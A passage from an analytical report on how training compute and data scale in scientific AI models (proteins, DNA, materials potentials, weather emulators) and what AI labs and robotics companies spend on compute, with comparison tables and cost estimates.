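| Cheng and colleagues | predicting amino acids | steady gains with enough varied data |
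| ESMC | predicting contacts | steady gains |
| ProGen3 | generating proteins that cells can make | more protein families |
| ProGen3 | ranking mutations after training on laboratory data | larger models gain more |

The last row suggests a way to reconcile them. A larger model may contain more information about function than its raw probabilities show, and laboratory data may help separate that information from the effects of ancestry. If so, companies that can measure many protein variants would benefit most from a larger training run.

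Even steady gains on benchmarks may not make a model more useful. OpenAI built a small protein model, GPT-4b micro, with the biotech company Retro Biosciences. OpenAI's *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences* reports predictable gains in perplexity and on protein benchmarks as the model's size and data increased. But it adds that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value because nobody knows whether better scores carry over to the laboratory.

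### Structure predictors

To supplement the few experimental structures, developers of structure predictors use self-training, in which a model learns partly from its own confident predictions.

DeepMind used this method for AlphaFold 2 in 2021. It first trained a network on experimental structures, then used it to predict the structures of about 350,000 proteins without experimental structures. It kept the confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of predicted and experimental structures. DeepMind cropped the proteins and removed some of the related sequences that the network normally receives, so the new network had to reach the same answer with less information. This training made the network considerably more accurate.

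Self-training adds variety because the extra proteins come from families that laboratories have not studied. It cannot correct the first network's confident mistakes, since the second network is trained to reproduce them. Training on a different model's predictions can reduce such mistakes. AlphaFold 3, which generates structures by gradually removing noise, tended to give the floppy parts of proteins compact shapes they do not have. DeepMind reduced this error by adding training examples from an earlier AlphaFold model, which predicted those parts as loose ribbons.

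Meta trained ESMFold on about 325,000 experimental structures and 12 million predicted by AlphaFold 2, so more than nine in ten of the distinct structures came from another model. Developers can produce more predicted structures by using more compute.

Biohub released ESMFold2, the successor to ESMFold, in May 2026. Its architecture is adapted from AlphaFold 3's, according to *biological molecules as language*. Like ESMFold, it builds on a protein language model, in this case a frozen ESMC 6B, which supplies its representations of protein sequences. Including the compute used to train ESMC 6B, ESMFold2 took at least 2.37×10²³ FLOP to train, about 16 times the rough estimate for AlphaFold. Grok 4 used about 2,100 times as much as ESMFold2.

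AlphaFold 3 normally needs an alignment, a set of related sequences collected from databases. Biohub reports that ESMFold2, even without an alignment, predicts how antibodies attach to their targets more accurately than AlphaFold 3. When given an alignment, it also beat AlphaFold 3 and another open model, Protenix-v1, on protein complexes in general. ESMFold2's pretrained language model evidently supplies much of the information an alignment would. Because ESMFold2 and AlphaFold 3 also differ in data and design, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from compute.

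More compute at run time also improves predictions. A structure predictor that starts from random noise gives a different answer each time, so a biologist can generate many and keep the one with the highest confidence score. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of including a right answer, though the biologist will still pick a wrong one if it has the highest score. ESMFold2 improved consistently as Biohub generated more predictions with it, and DeepMind had found that AlphaFold 3's antibody predictions kept improving with up to a thousand starting points. The training totals exclude this computation, and laboratories can buy more of it without training a new model.

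### Evo 2 and genome models

Lower loss is a less reliable sign of usefulness in DNA models than in protein models. Most of the DNA in animals and plants does not encode proteins, and much of it consists of repeats. A model can lower its loss by learning the repeats without learning anything about genes, so Evo 2's training gave repetitive DNA less weight.

The Arc Institute and its partners also trained a smaller Evo 2, with 7 billion parameters, on 2.4 trillion DNA letters. The 40-billion-parameter version took about 22 times as much compute. Any difference between the two could come from model size or training data, so comparing them is a poor way to measure the effect of either.

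Evo 2, which was trained only to predict DNA, can do useful work without laboratory labels. The Arc Institute reports that it distinguished harmless mutations in the breast cancer gene BRCA1 from potentially harmful ones with more than 90% accuracy. This result does not show how much of the training compute was necessary.

Evo 2's training run was one of the largest in biology to date, but its scale did not make up for missing data. For safety, the developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Although the model trained on trillions of letters of DNA from other organisms, its predictions of how mutations affect human viral proteins were about as poor as chance.

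By the rule used to match the size of language models to their training data, Evo 2's data could support a much larger network. A useful experiment would be to train one on the same data and compare the two models on predicting the effects of mutations as well as on loss.

### Protein designs from general-purpose models

Biologists may also be able to benefit from the compute already used to train frontier language models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* presented proteins that GPT-6.2 had designed by reasoning and writing code. In the main experiment, the model designed minibinders, small proteins meant to attach to a chosen target. For one target, it proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support the fit.

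A partner company, Onava, made 322 of the designs and found evidence of binding for 35, or 10.9%. All five targets had at least one binder, but 18 of the 35 were for IL-17A and only one was for TrkA (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*).

GPT-6.2 supplied the three-dimensional shapes, a specialised model called SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids, and Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 selected which designs to test. The table compares the result with those of more specialised systems.

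| Designer | Targets | Share of designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2, with specialised models for sequences and selection | 5 | 10.9% |
| RFdiffusion, in its original paper | 5 | 19% |
| Claude, running specialised design models | 15 | 27% |
| ESMFold2, minibinders | 5 | 36–88% |

The RFdiffusion figure appears in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. RFdiffusion is a specialised model from 2023 that generates protein shapes. Hit rates depend heavily on the targets, how designs are selected and what a laboratory counts as binding, so small differences in the table mean little. But RFdiffusion's original tests included three of OpenAI's targets (PD-L1, IL-7Rα and TrkA), and only 9 of GPT-6.2's hits were on those three. If OpenAI tested the same number of designs for each target, GPT-6.2's success rate on them was below 5%.

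GPT-6.2 did better when it started from a known structure, which is an easier task because the original protein already has a shape that works. When it wrote new amino acid sequences for existing shapes, 85% of the designs for one target bound to it, as did 62% of the designs for another. When it redesigned parts of antibodies, 128 of 182 variants kept binding in one set and 179 of 272 in another.

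General models are also improving quickly at designing protein shapes. On MotifBench, which tests whether a model can design a protein around a given structural feature, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the benchmark's computational criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. OpenAI has not yet tested the internal model's MotifBench designs in a laboratory.

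Frontier language models remain far behind specialised models at predicting a protein's structure from its sequence. Faisal reports an average score of 0.38 for OpenAI's best internal model and 0.93 for ESMFold2, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But at predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, GPT-6.2 scored 93%, compared with 50% for the specialised model DiffDock-L. OpenAI warns that some of its benchmark scores may partly reflect memory, because the test structures were public.

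In the work behind the Claude figure, Claude did the planning and specialised models did the protein modelling. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave Claude 16 targets and let it choose, install and run existing design and structure models. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins. One target clumped together and gave no usable measurements. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 bound, including at least one for each of 14 targets. Better specialised models would make this approach more effective too.

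## What larger training runs have achieved in materials and weather modelling

Developers of materials models can calculate new training data, while weather modellers depend on a single record of past weather. Larger training runs have lowered the error of materials models along clear scaling laws, but how much chemists gain from this is less clear. Scaling studies of weather models are newer and smaller, and the atmosphere limits how far ahead any model can forecast.

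### Training data from quantum mechanics

Interatomic potentials are trained on results from density functional theory (DFT), the standard way to calculate the energy of a group of atoms from quantum mechanics. The exact equations describe all the electrons jointly and become too hard to solve for more than a few. DFT instead uses the electron density, the average number of electrons at each point in space. The density determines the energy, but nobody knows the exact formula for the part of the energy that covers how electrons avoid each other, so physicists use approximations called functionals. A program starts with a guessed density, calculates how the electrons would respond to it, corrects the guess and repeats until the density stops changing. It then outputs the energy and the force on each atom, which are the training labels.

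The computing time for DFT grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so a molecule twice as large takes about eight times as long. The time to run an interatomic potential grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. Berkeley Lab, an American national laboratory, says that potentials can produce predictions of the same quality as DFT's 10,000 times faster.

Meta made two of the largest public datasets of this kind, the second with Berkeley Lab and several universities. For *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models*, Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and colleagues (2024) started from a public collection of about 4.5 million crystals, nearly all with their atoms at rest in stable positions. Simulations of hot or strained crystals also include unstable arrangements, so they distorted the crystals in several ways. In one, they made 500 randomly shaken versions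 of a crystal and used an existing potential to choose five with plausible energies. They also ran short DFT simulations at 1,000 and 3,000 kelvin and let some shaken crystals settle again, keeping every step.

For *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*, Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2025) cut fragments out of protein structures, attached molecules to metal atoms by computer, and took clusters of ions and solvent from simulated battery fluids. Partway through, they trained potentials on the data they had and used them to generate more structures, partly to find where the potentials were inaccurate. Meta ran nearly all the calculations on servers that would otherwise have been idle.

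| | OMat24 | OMol25 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 118 million | 140 million |
| Typical size | mostly 20 atoms or fewer | 50 atoms on average |
| Processor time | 400 million core-hours | 6.6 billion core-hours |
| Core-hours per calculation | 3.4 | 47 |
| FLOP, if every core ran at peak speed | 5.6×10²² | 9.3×10²³ |
| FLOP at 10% of peak speed | 5.6×10²¹ | 9.3×10²² |

The last two rows use a peak of 39.2 billion operations a second per core, which the American supercomputing centre NERSC gives for one of its machines. Meta used a mixture of servers, and 10% is a guess at the share of peak that DFT programs achieve, so the totals could be several times too high or too low.

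Training on the data took less compute than generating it. *UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) trained Meta's family of potentials on OMat24, a large part of OMol25 and three other datasets. It estimates that training such a network takes about 270 FLOP per parameter per atom, because the network uses each parameter many times for every atom. At that rate, pretraining the largest model, UMA-L, took about 2×10²² FLOP. Calculating OMat24 and OMol25 took roughly five times as much, assuming the processors ran at 10% of peak speed. By contrast, NVIDIA used about 40% as much compute to generate video for the robot policy GR00T-N1 as to train the policy on it.

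The difference in cost is larger, because DFT needs more precise arithmetic than training does. According to NERSC, an A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic but at most 19.5 trillion in the 64-bit arithmetic that DFT programs generally use. At an assumed price of one cent per core-hour, OMol25 would have cost $66 million. UMA-L took about 95,000 chip-hours on H100s, including later training stages, which would cost about $190,000 at $2 an hour.

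### Scaling laws for interatomic potentials

UMA's training set holds 459 million structures with more than 30 billion atoms. To choose a network size, Wood and colleagues set several compute budgets between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP and trained networks of different sizes at each. For ordinary networks, the best number of parameters N grew with compute C, and the lowest loss L fell with N:

N ∝ C^0.61 and L ∝ N^(−0.29), so L ∝ C^(−0.18)

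The loss combines errors in energy and force. Each tenfold increase in compute cut it by about a third, compared with 7.5% for the masked protein models of Cheng and colleagues. The two losses measure different things, but materials models would be expected to gain more because their loss has a lower floor. The amino acid at a masked position can't be predicted with certainty, so a protein model's loss stays high. A DFT program gives almost exactly the same energy for the same atoms and settings, and Wood and colleagues fitted an irreducible error close to zero.

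The design of the network affects how fast the error falls. When a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces turn with it. An "equivariant" network has this rule built in, while an ordinary one has to learn it from examples. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four designs on 34 million molecules from OMol25, using each molecule once, and found that building in the rule keeps mattering as models grow. In language and vision, researchers have often found that such built-in rules stop mattering once models are large enough.

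| Network | Data exponent | Size exponent | Compute exponent | Error cut by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no built-in symmetry | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 28% |
| EGNN, simple symmetry | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC, distances and angles | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 44% |
| eSEN, detailed symmetry | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 60% |

With a hundred times the compute, the ordinary network's error would fall by about half and eSEN's by 84%. Adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry did not give the ordinary network the same benefit.

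UMA is based on eSEN, but its compute exponent is 0.18, compared with 0.40 for eSEN. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used networks that fit on a single chip and electrically neutral molecules, mostly organic. Wood and colleagues trained on crystals, catalysts, porous materials and charged molecules at once, which is harder. The lower exponent is probably the better guide to how a large general-purpose model would scale.

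Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, tested directly how much such exponents depend on the experiment. They trained three designs on 10,000 to 1.16 million crystal structures, chosen in ten different ways, and fitted

error = floor + (N/N₀)^(−α)

where N is now the number of structures and N₀ is a constant. For a given design, α varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2 with the way of choosing structures. The fitted floor sometimes fell to almost zero when a method did badly on small datasets, so it says little about the true limit.

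No method of choosing training structures consistently beat random selection when the test crystals came from the same collection. On a different collection, giving rare chemical formulas more weight helped. Methods that picked structures to be as different as possible, as judged by an existing potential, often did worse than random selection. The best predictor of success was how closely the elements in the training set matched those in the test set. More compute lets a company label more structures, but the company still has to choose which ones.

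Energy errors also fell faster than force errors in all these experiments. Simulations move atoms according to the forces, so a scaling law for energy alone would overstate how much simulations improve.

### Errors in the labels

A potential trained on DFT data learns the errors of the functional used to generate the data, as well as the physics. OMat24 uses the PBE functional, which takes fairly little compute but is often inaccurate for metals whose electrons interact strongly.

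Barroso-Luque and colleagues recalculated about 240,000 hypothetical crystals with OMat24's settings, which differ from an older standard mainly in how they treat the inner electrons of some elements. This changed the calculated energies by an average of 52 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt, the usual unit of energy for atoms) per atom. UMA-M, the medium-sized UMA model, has an average error of 18 meV per atom on a test set built from the same crystals. The small change of settings matters more than the model's remaining error, although much of the 52 meV is a constant shift for particular elements, which researchers can correct.

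Suppose a DFT method differs from experiment by 50 meV per atom, and a potential differs from the DFT by 18 meV. If the two errors are independent, the total is √(50² + 18²), or 53 meV. Under UMA's scaling law, 100 times the training compute would reduce the potential's error to 8 meV, but the total only to 51 meV. More accurate training labels would help far more. OMol25's functional is already among the most accurate available, and Levine and colleagues say the only consistently better kind takes too much computation. They also had to use unusually fine numerical settings, because typical ones left inconsistencies about as large as the errors of the best potentials.

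Not all of the training data needs accurate labels. A developer can pretrain on a large dataset that is easy to produce and then train further on a small, accurate one, much as robotics companies train on human video and then on a few hours of robot data.

### The speed of a simulation

The need to run simulations quickly limits the size of a potential, much as the need to react quickly limits the size of a robot policy. Atoms vibrate so fast that each step of a simulation covers only about a femtosecond, so simulating a nanosecond takes about a million steps. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a lab can split the atoms among many chips but can't run the steps at the same time.

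| Model | Active parameters | Steps a second, 1,000 atoms on one H100 | Simulated time per day | Time to simulate a microsecond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMA-S | 6 million | 16 | 1.4 ns | 2 years |
| UMA-M | 50 million | 3 | 0.26 ns | 11 years |
| UMA-L | 700 million | 1.6 | 0.14 ns | 20 years |

Wood and colleagues recommend the smallest model for long simulations and describe UMA-L as a proof of principle. Better software can recover some speed. A newer version of UMA-S runs 24 steps a second, and *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes ways to make the computation grow only linearly with several measures of a model's complexity, whereas it can grow exponentially in a naive implementation.

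UMA-S and UMA-M also reduce computation by using a mixture of experts. The blend of experts depends on the elements, the total charge and similar properties that stay fixed as the atoms move, so a program can merge the experts into one small network before a simulation starts. UMA-M has 1.4 billion parameters in total, but only the 50 million listed in the table are active. In tests with eight experts, such a model matched an ordinary network about 2.5 times its active size. The advantage had nearly disappeared at 700 million active parameters, and Wood and colleagues suspect that the dataset had become the limit.

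Many uses don't require a long simulation. To find out whether a new crystal is stable, a chemist lets its simulated atoms settle and calculates the energy, which may take a few hundred steps. Even a slow potential does this far faster than DFT.

### From lower error to better predictions

The table compares UMA models on tests closer to what chemists want to know. UMA-S-1.2, a 2026 version of the small model, has more experts and was trained on more data with more precise arithmetic.

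| Test | UMA-S-1.1 (6M active) | UMA-M-1.1 (50M active) | UMA-S-1.2 (6M active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding stable crystals (score, 1 is perfect) | 0.913 | 0.929 | 0.921 |
| Finding how molecules settle on catalysts (success rate) | 67% | 72% | 66% |
| Strain in drug molecules (error, meV) | 4.9 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Heat conduction in crystals (error, relative scale) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Binding energy of molecular crystals (error, kJ/mol) | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
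| Gas uptake in unfamiliar porous materials (error, meV) | 290 | 294 | 303 |

The medium model is clearly better on catalysts and drug molecules, but on the last two tests it is either no better or worse. For heat conduction, changing the small model's data and training improved results more than using eight times as many active parameters did. The errors for porous materials are about three times the level that Wood and colleagues consider useful, and larger models have not reduced them.

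Matbench Discovery, which tests how well models identify stable crystals, is the field's best-known benchmark. All the UMA models do well on it, and Wood and colleagues think larger ones are unlikely to do much better. UMA-L did worse than expected on alloys that mix several metals at random, which they take as a sign of overfitting.

Some errors come from a lack of variety in the training data. Potentials trained mainly on crystals whose atoms are near their resting positions predict forces that are too weak when the atoms are far from those positions, an error researchers call softening. Training on OMat24's distorted crystals removed most of it. But developers usually fine-tune a model on older data before submitting it to Matbench Discovery, because the benchmark uses the older DFT settings. Barroso-Luque and colleagues found that this brought back some of the softening. One fine-tuned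 model predicted crystal vibrations less accurately than a version that was never trained on OMat24.

More compute cannot fix some design flaws. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a network in which each atom receives information only from its nearest neighbours, and only once, cannot learn longer-range effects from more data. UMA-S and UMA-M ignore direct interactions beyond 6 ångströms, so they treat a molecule 7 ångströms above a catalyst as if it were isolated.

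### A hundred times UMA's compute

A run a hundred times larger than UMA-L's would use about 2×10²⁴ FLOP, close to the compute behind Evo 2. At UMA-L's efficiency, which was only about 8% of the chips' peak speed in pretraining, it would cost some $19 million. UMA's fits give two ways to use it:

| | Parameters | Atoms in the training data | Predicted fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing data, larger network | 70 billion | unchanged | 45% |
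| Best split between the two | 12 billion | 6 times as many | 56% |

The fits imply that most of the gain needs no new calculations, but they leave out overfitting, which Wood and colleagues already saw when they went through the data more than two or three times. The trend held when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh repeated 1% of their data a hundred times, although they had to rotate the molecules at random for the ordinary network, and all their networks were small enough for one chip. A network of 70 billion parameters would also be about a hundred times slower to run than UMA-L, though developers could avoid this by using it only to train a smaller one.

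The second option requires roughly 150 billion more atoms. OMat24 took about 0.2 core-hours per atom and OMol25 about 1.1, so the calculations would take 27 to 170 billion core-hours, or 4 to 26 times as many as OMol25. This would occupy a million cores for 3 to 20 years. That is a lot of computing for a university, but Meta ran OMol25's calculations, about a quarter of the lower estimate, on idle servers.

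A hundredfold increase in training compute could therefore plausibly help materials modelling today, mostly with chemistry that existing potentials handle badly and for producing smaller, faster models. A company would have to spend far more on labels than on training.

### One record of the weather

Weather emulators learn from reanalyses, and nearly all use ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. To make it, the centre ran a single version of its forecasting model over past decades. For each twelve-hour period, it adjusted the model's state to fit measurements from satellites, balloons, ships, aircraft and ground stations. ERA5 estimates the state of the whole atmosphere for every hour since 1940, on a grid with points about 31 kilometres apart. Most emulators use the years from 1979 onward, which have much better satellite coverage.

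ERA5 depends heavily on its forecasting model in places with few measurements. An emulator trained on ERA5 therefore learns that model's errors too, just as a potential trained on DFT learns DFT's errors.

The weather record also contains less independent data than its size suggests, because the atmosphere usually changes little in six hours. GraphCast trained on about 57,000 atmospheric states, taken six hours apart over 39 years. If the global pattern takes around five days to change completely, those years contain only about 2,850 independent patterns. This figure understates the useful data, since a storm over Japan is largely unrelated to the weather in Chile on the same day and the network learns from both. But training on hourly states would give six times as much data with very little new information.

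Limited training data hurts forecasts of rare events most. A heatwave that breaks every record has no equal in the training data, and repeating the data does not add one. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) cites a study titled *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

### Larger weather models

Researchers have only recently begun to measure how emulators improve with scale. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) notes that most earlier work studied a single model at a single size.

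The most systematic study so far is *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian et al., 2026). Subramanian and colleagues trained a deliberately simple network on ERA5 in many sizes. Developers normally need a separate run for each compute budget, because they plan a run's whole schedule around its length. Budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 units would therefore take 15 units in all. Subramanian and colleagues instead kept one run going at a constant learning rate (the size of each update to the parameters) and branched off a short final phase at each budget, which gave them results for all four budgets using little more than 8 units. The errors were as low as those of separate runs, or lower.

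With this method they found that each compute budget has a best split between network size and data, as in language models. Subramanian and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of several published emulator designs, in which only some followed this pattern. Its largest runs used 10¹⁸ FLOP and less than one pass through the data. GraphCast used about 7,500 times as much compute, so the comparison provides little evidence about models of practical size.

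Both studies measured the error of a single step, but a ten-day forecast takes 40 six-hour steps, and the errors in each step carry into the next. An emulator can also lower its average error by blurring the forecast, because a storm predicted in slightly the wrong place counts as two errors, one at the predicted location and one at the actual location. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (2026) uses the same network and data to study how scaling changes over longer forecasts and between variables such as wind and humidity.

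Microsoft's Aurora is the best-known attempt to train a weather model on more than ERA5. It has 1.3 billion parameters, 35 times as many as GraphCast, and Bodnar and colleagues pretrained it on more than a million hours of data that included other reanalyses, archived forecasts and climate simulations. More varied data improved the results, including for extreme weather. Larger versions also had lower error, but only by about 5% for each tenfold increase in parameters. Bodnar and colleagues then adapted the model to a finer grid of about 11 kilometres, using recent data from the European centre.

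A finer grid is an easy way to use more compute. Going from GraphCast's 28 kilometres to 3 would multiply the number of grid points by about 87, and the training compute by about as much if the network stayed the same. At that spacing a model can represent individual thunderstorms, but ERA5 does not contain them, so the developer would need other training data. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) cites several regional emulators with grids this fine, which can use local records.

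### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Small errors in the estimate of the atmosphere's current state grow until the forecast is no better than the average for the season. If an error doubled every two days regardless of its size, each halving of the initial error would extend the useful forecast by two days, and there would be no limit to how far ahead forecasts could be useful.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that small features spoil this. Errors in a thundercloud grow within an hour or so, then spread to larger and larger features. Suppose errors take five days to spread from the second-largest weather systems to the largest, and that each halving in size shortens the time to 0.63 of the previous one, as turbulence theory suggests for part of the atmosphere. Knowing the state of the air down to ever smaller scales would then give

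5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + 1.3 + ... = 13.5 days

and never more. This is the strict meaning of the "butterfly effect", and estimates of the limit for day-to-day weather are usually around two weeks.

Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast to question that limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They ran forecasts from ERA5, compared them with what happened, and adjusted the starting state until the forecast fitted better. Errors at ten days fell by 86% on average, and some skill remained beyond 30 days.

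No forecaster could do this in practice, because it requires knowing the later weather. The result also shows how well GraphCast can predict the weather, which may differ from how predictable the weather is. When Vonich and Hakim gave the corrected starting states to another emulator, Pangu-Weather, its errors fell by at most 21%, and the benefit peaked after four days. Much of the correction therefore compensated for GraphCast's faults.

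A more basic objection is that an emulator like Pangu-Weather can forecast well and still be the wrong tool for finding how far ahead weather can be predicted. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, added tiny errors to Pangu-Weather's starting state. The errors lacked the very fast initial growth seen in conventional models, so the results wrongly implied that good enough measurements would allow forecasts any length of time ahead. With errors as large as those in today's measurements, Pangu-Weather behaved much more like a conventional model.

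Even if the limit is two weeks, forecasts still fall short of it. Part of the remaining error comes from the measurements, and training compute can't reduce that. More compute could still improve the model and its estimates of how likely different outcomes are.

### Google DeepMind's hurricane model

Google DeepMind's hurricane model, published in *Nature* in August 2026, is the clearest recent success in AI forecasting. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), its three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared it with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. Up to 6 September, its predictions of storm paths were as much as 30% better at five days, and its predictions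 of storm strength were about as good.

Neither comparison varied the model's size or training compute, so neither can show how much of the gain came from scale. The data probably contributed a lot. DeepMind trained the version it introduced in June 2025 on a reanalysis and a separate database of the positions, sizes and wind speeds of nearly 5,000 past cyclones. ERA5's grid is too coarse to capture the core of a hurricane, so it underestimates the strongest winds. An emulator trained on ERA5 alone would learn the same error, and longer training would not correct it. Scale may have contributed more to track forecasts, because storm tracks depend mostly on winds over thousands of kilometres, which ERA5 represents well.

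### A hundred times GraphCast's compute

Training a weather model with a hundred times GraphCast's compute would take about 7.5×10²³ FLOP. At 35% utilisation, that is 600,000 H100-hours, or about $1.2 million at $2 an hour. This is little for Google or a national weather service, so price is a poor explanation for why today's weather emulators aren't larger.

There is no good evidence that a run of this size would much improve a model trained only on ERA5 at its present resolution. Aurora's gain of 5% per tenfold increase in parameters is small, and the newer scaling laws come from much smaller runs and single forecast steps. A run this large could more plausibly be used for a kilometre-scale grid and for training on simulated weather. Weather agencies would first have to produce the data by running conventional models on supercomputers, and the emulator would reproduce those models' errors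 in clouds and rain.

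## What is spent now, and how fast investment could close the gap

Price does little to explain why weather emulators and most of the other models compared here are small. The prices in the table assume $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilisation, except for UMA-L's, which is based on the chip-hours Meta used.

| Model | Compute for the existing run | A run 100 times larger | Data for the larger run |
|---|---|---|---|
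| GraphCast (weather) | $12,000 | $1.2 million | the past offers no more weather |
| GR00T-N1.5, robot training only | $160,000 | $16 million | about ten times the recordings |
| UMA-L (materials) | $190,000 | $19 million | $270 million to $1.7 billion of DFT calculations |
| ESMC 6B (proteins) | $380,000 | $38 million | public, but with many near-copies |
| Evo 2 (DNA) | $3.6 million | $360 million | about three times the DNA, by the rule for text |

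Only the larger Evo 2 run would cost as much as a big funding round. At one cent per core-hour, the new labels for materials would cost 14 to 90 times as much as the training. Science developers have often not had to pay for such data, because others produced and released datasets such as ERA5 and OMol25.

### What language companies spend

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026). That is more than the $8.945 billion it spent in the whole first half of the year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). In 2023 it spent $433 million. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI's president has testified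 that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026).

Much of this money pays for answering customers' requests. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on compute to serve customers, so research and training took about 60% of the total.

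Companies use most of their research compute for work other than the final training runs of released models, such as trying out ideas at small scale, generating synthetic data and training models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share used for final training runs at three companies. Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

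| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is the least certain. About 40% of its final-run spending went on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo family from final runs lowers the share to 12.2%, which is a lower bound because the research spending still includes Hailuo. For all the companies, final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

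These shares allow a rough estimate of what Anthropic now spends on final runs. If research still took 60% of its compute spending, and final runs took 9.6–22.6% of the research portion, Anthropic would have spent $0.6–1.3 billion on final runs in the third quarter of 2026. That would pay for one to three runs the size of Grok 4's, at $490 million each. The true number is probably lower. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.5 billion in all of 2025 to $17 billion in that quarter alone, so serving customers has probably taken a growing share of its chips. It also bought $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones.

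### What robotics companies have raised

The robotics companies' funding rounds of 2026 are large for start-ups. Dotson's *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence* (2026) covers the June part of Generalist's round, and 凤凰网's *Generalist AI融资超13亿，8VC领投* (2026) quotes a regulatory filing for the August part, about $198 million. Dina's *Genesis AI raises $500m at a $3.5bn valuation for its Eno robot* and *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (both 2026) and SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories* (2026) cover the other three companies.

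| Company | Money raised | Date | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence | at least $1 billion, still in talks | October 2026 | about $20 billion |
| Generalist | $600 million in two parts | June and August 2026 | $3 billion |
| Genesis AI | $500 million | November 2026 | $3.5 billion |
| Humanoid | $152 million | July 2026 | $1.35 billion |

The valuation is what investors think the whole company is worth, but the company can spend only the money it raises. The four rounds total about $2.25 billion, including the one that Physical Intelligence has not closed. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends that much on compute in three weeks.

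The robotics companies cannot put all their money into compute either. Genesis AI, for example, makes not only a model but also robot hands, a glove for recording human movements, a simulator and a complete robot (Voss, 2026, *Genesis AI Raises $500M to Rethink Robot Learning*). Humanoid has to build robots and get them working in factories. Generalist pays for thousands of recording devices and robots around the world, and had new internet lines laid to carry the recordings.

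The two Chinese language companies offer a rough guide to what share of a company's spending goes to final training runs. In Epoch AI's breakdown of their 2025 expenses, research compute made up 45% of MiniMax's total and 59% of Z.ai's. Multiplying these figures by Denain and Wu's estimates of the share of research compute used for final runs gives about 10% and 7% of total expenses. If Generalist divided its $600 million in the same way, it could spend $42–60 million on final runs, enough for roughly 3×10²⁵ FLOP. That is about 20 times the compute of the largest robot model of 2025 and a seventeenth of Grok 4's.

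Robotics companies will probably spend less than 7–10% on final training runs, because they also have to pay for recordings and hardware. They may also need more experiments for each final run. The final run of LAP, the academic robot policy whose developers disclosed their experiments, used only one-eightieth of the project's compute. Denain and Wu note that companies behind the frontier can run fewer experiments by copying what works for the leaders, which may explain MiniMax's high share. No robotics company is far enough ahead to have a proven method for the others to copy.

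Current budgets would allow much larger training runs than those known so far. If training GEN-1.5 took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, as the speed of Generalist's data pipeline suggests, it cost about $5 million, or less than 1% of the money Generalist has raised this year. NVIDIA, which has far more money, trained GR00T N1.5 on about a thousand H100s and GR00T N1.7 on 256 GB200s.

### Filling a frontier-sized robot run

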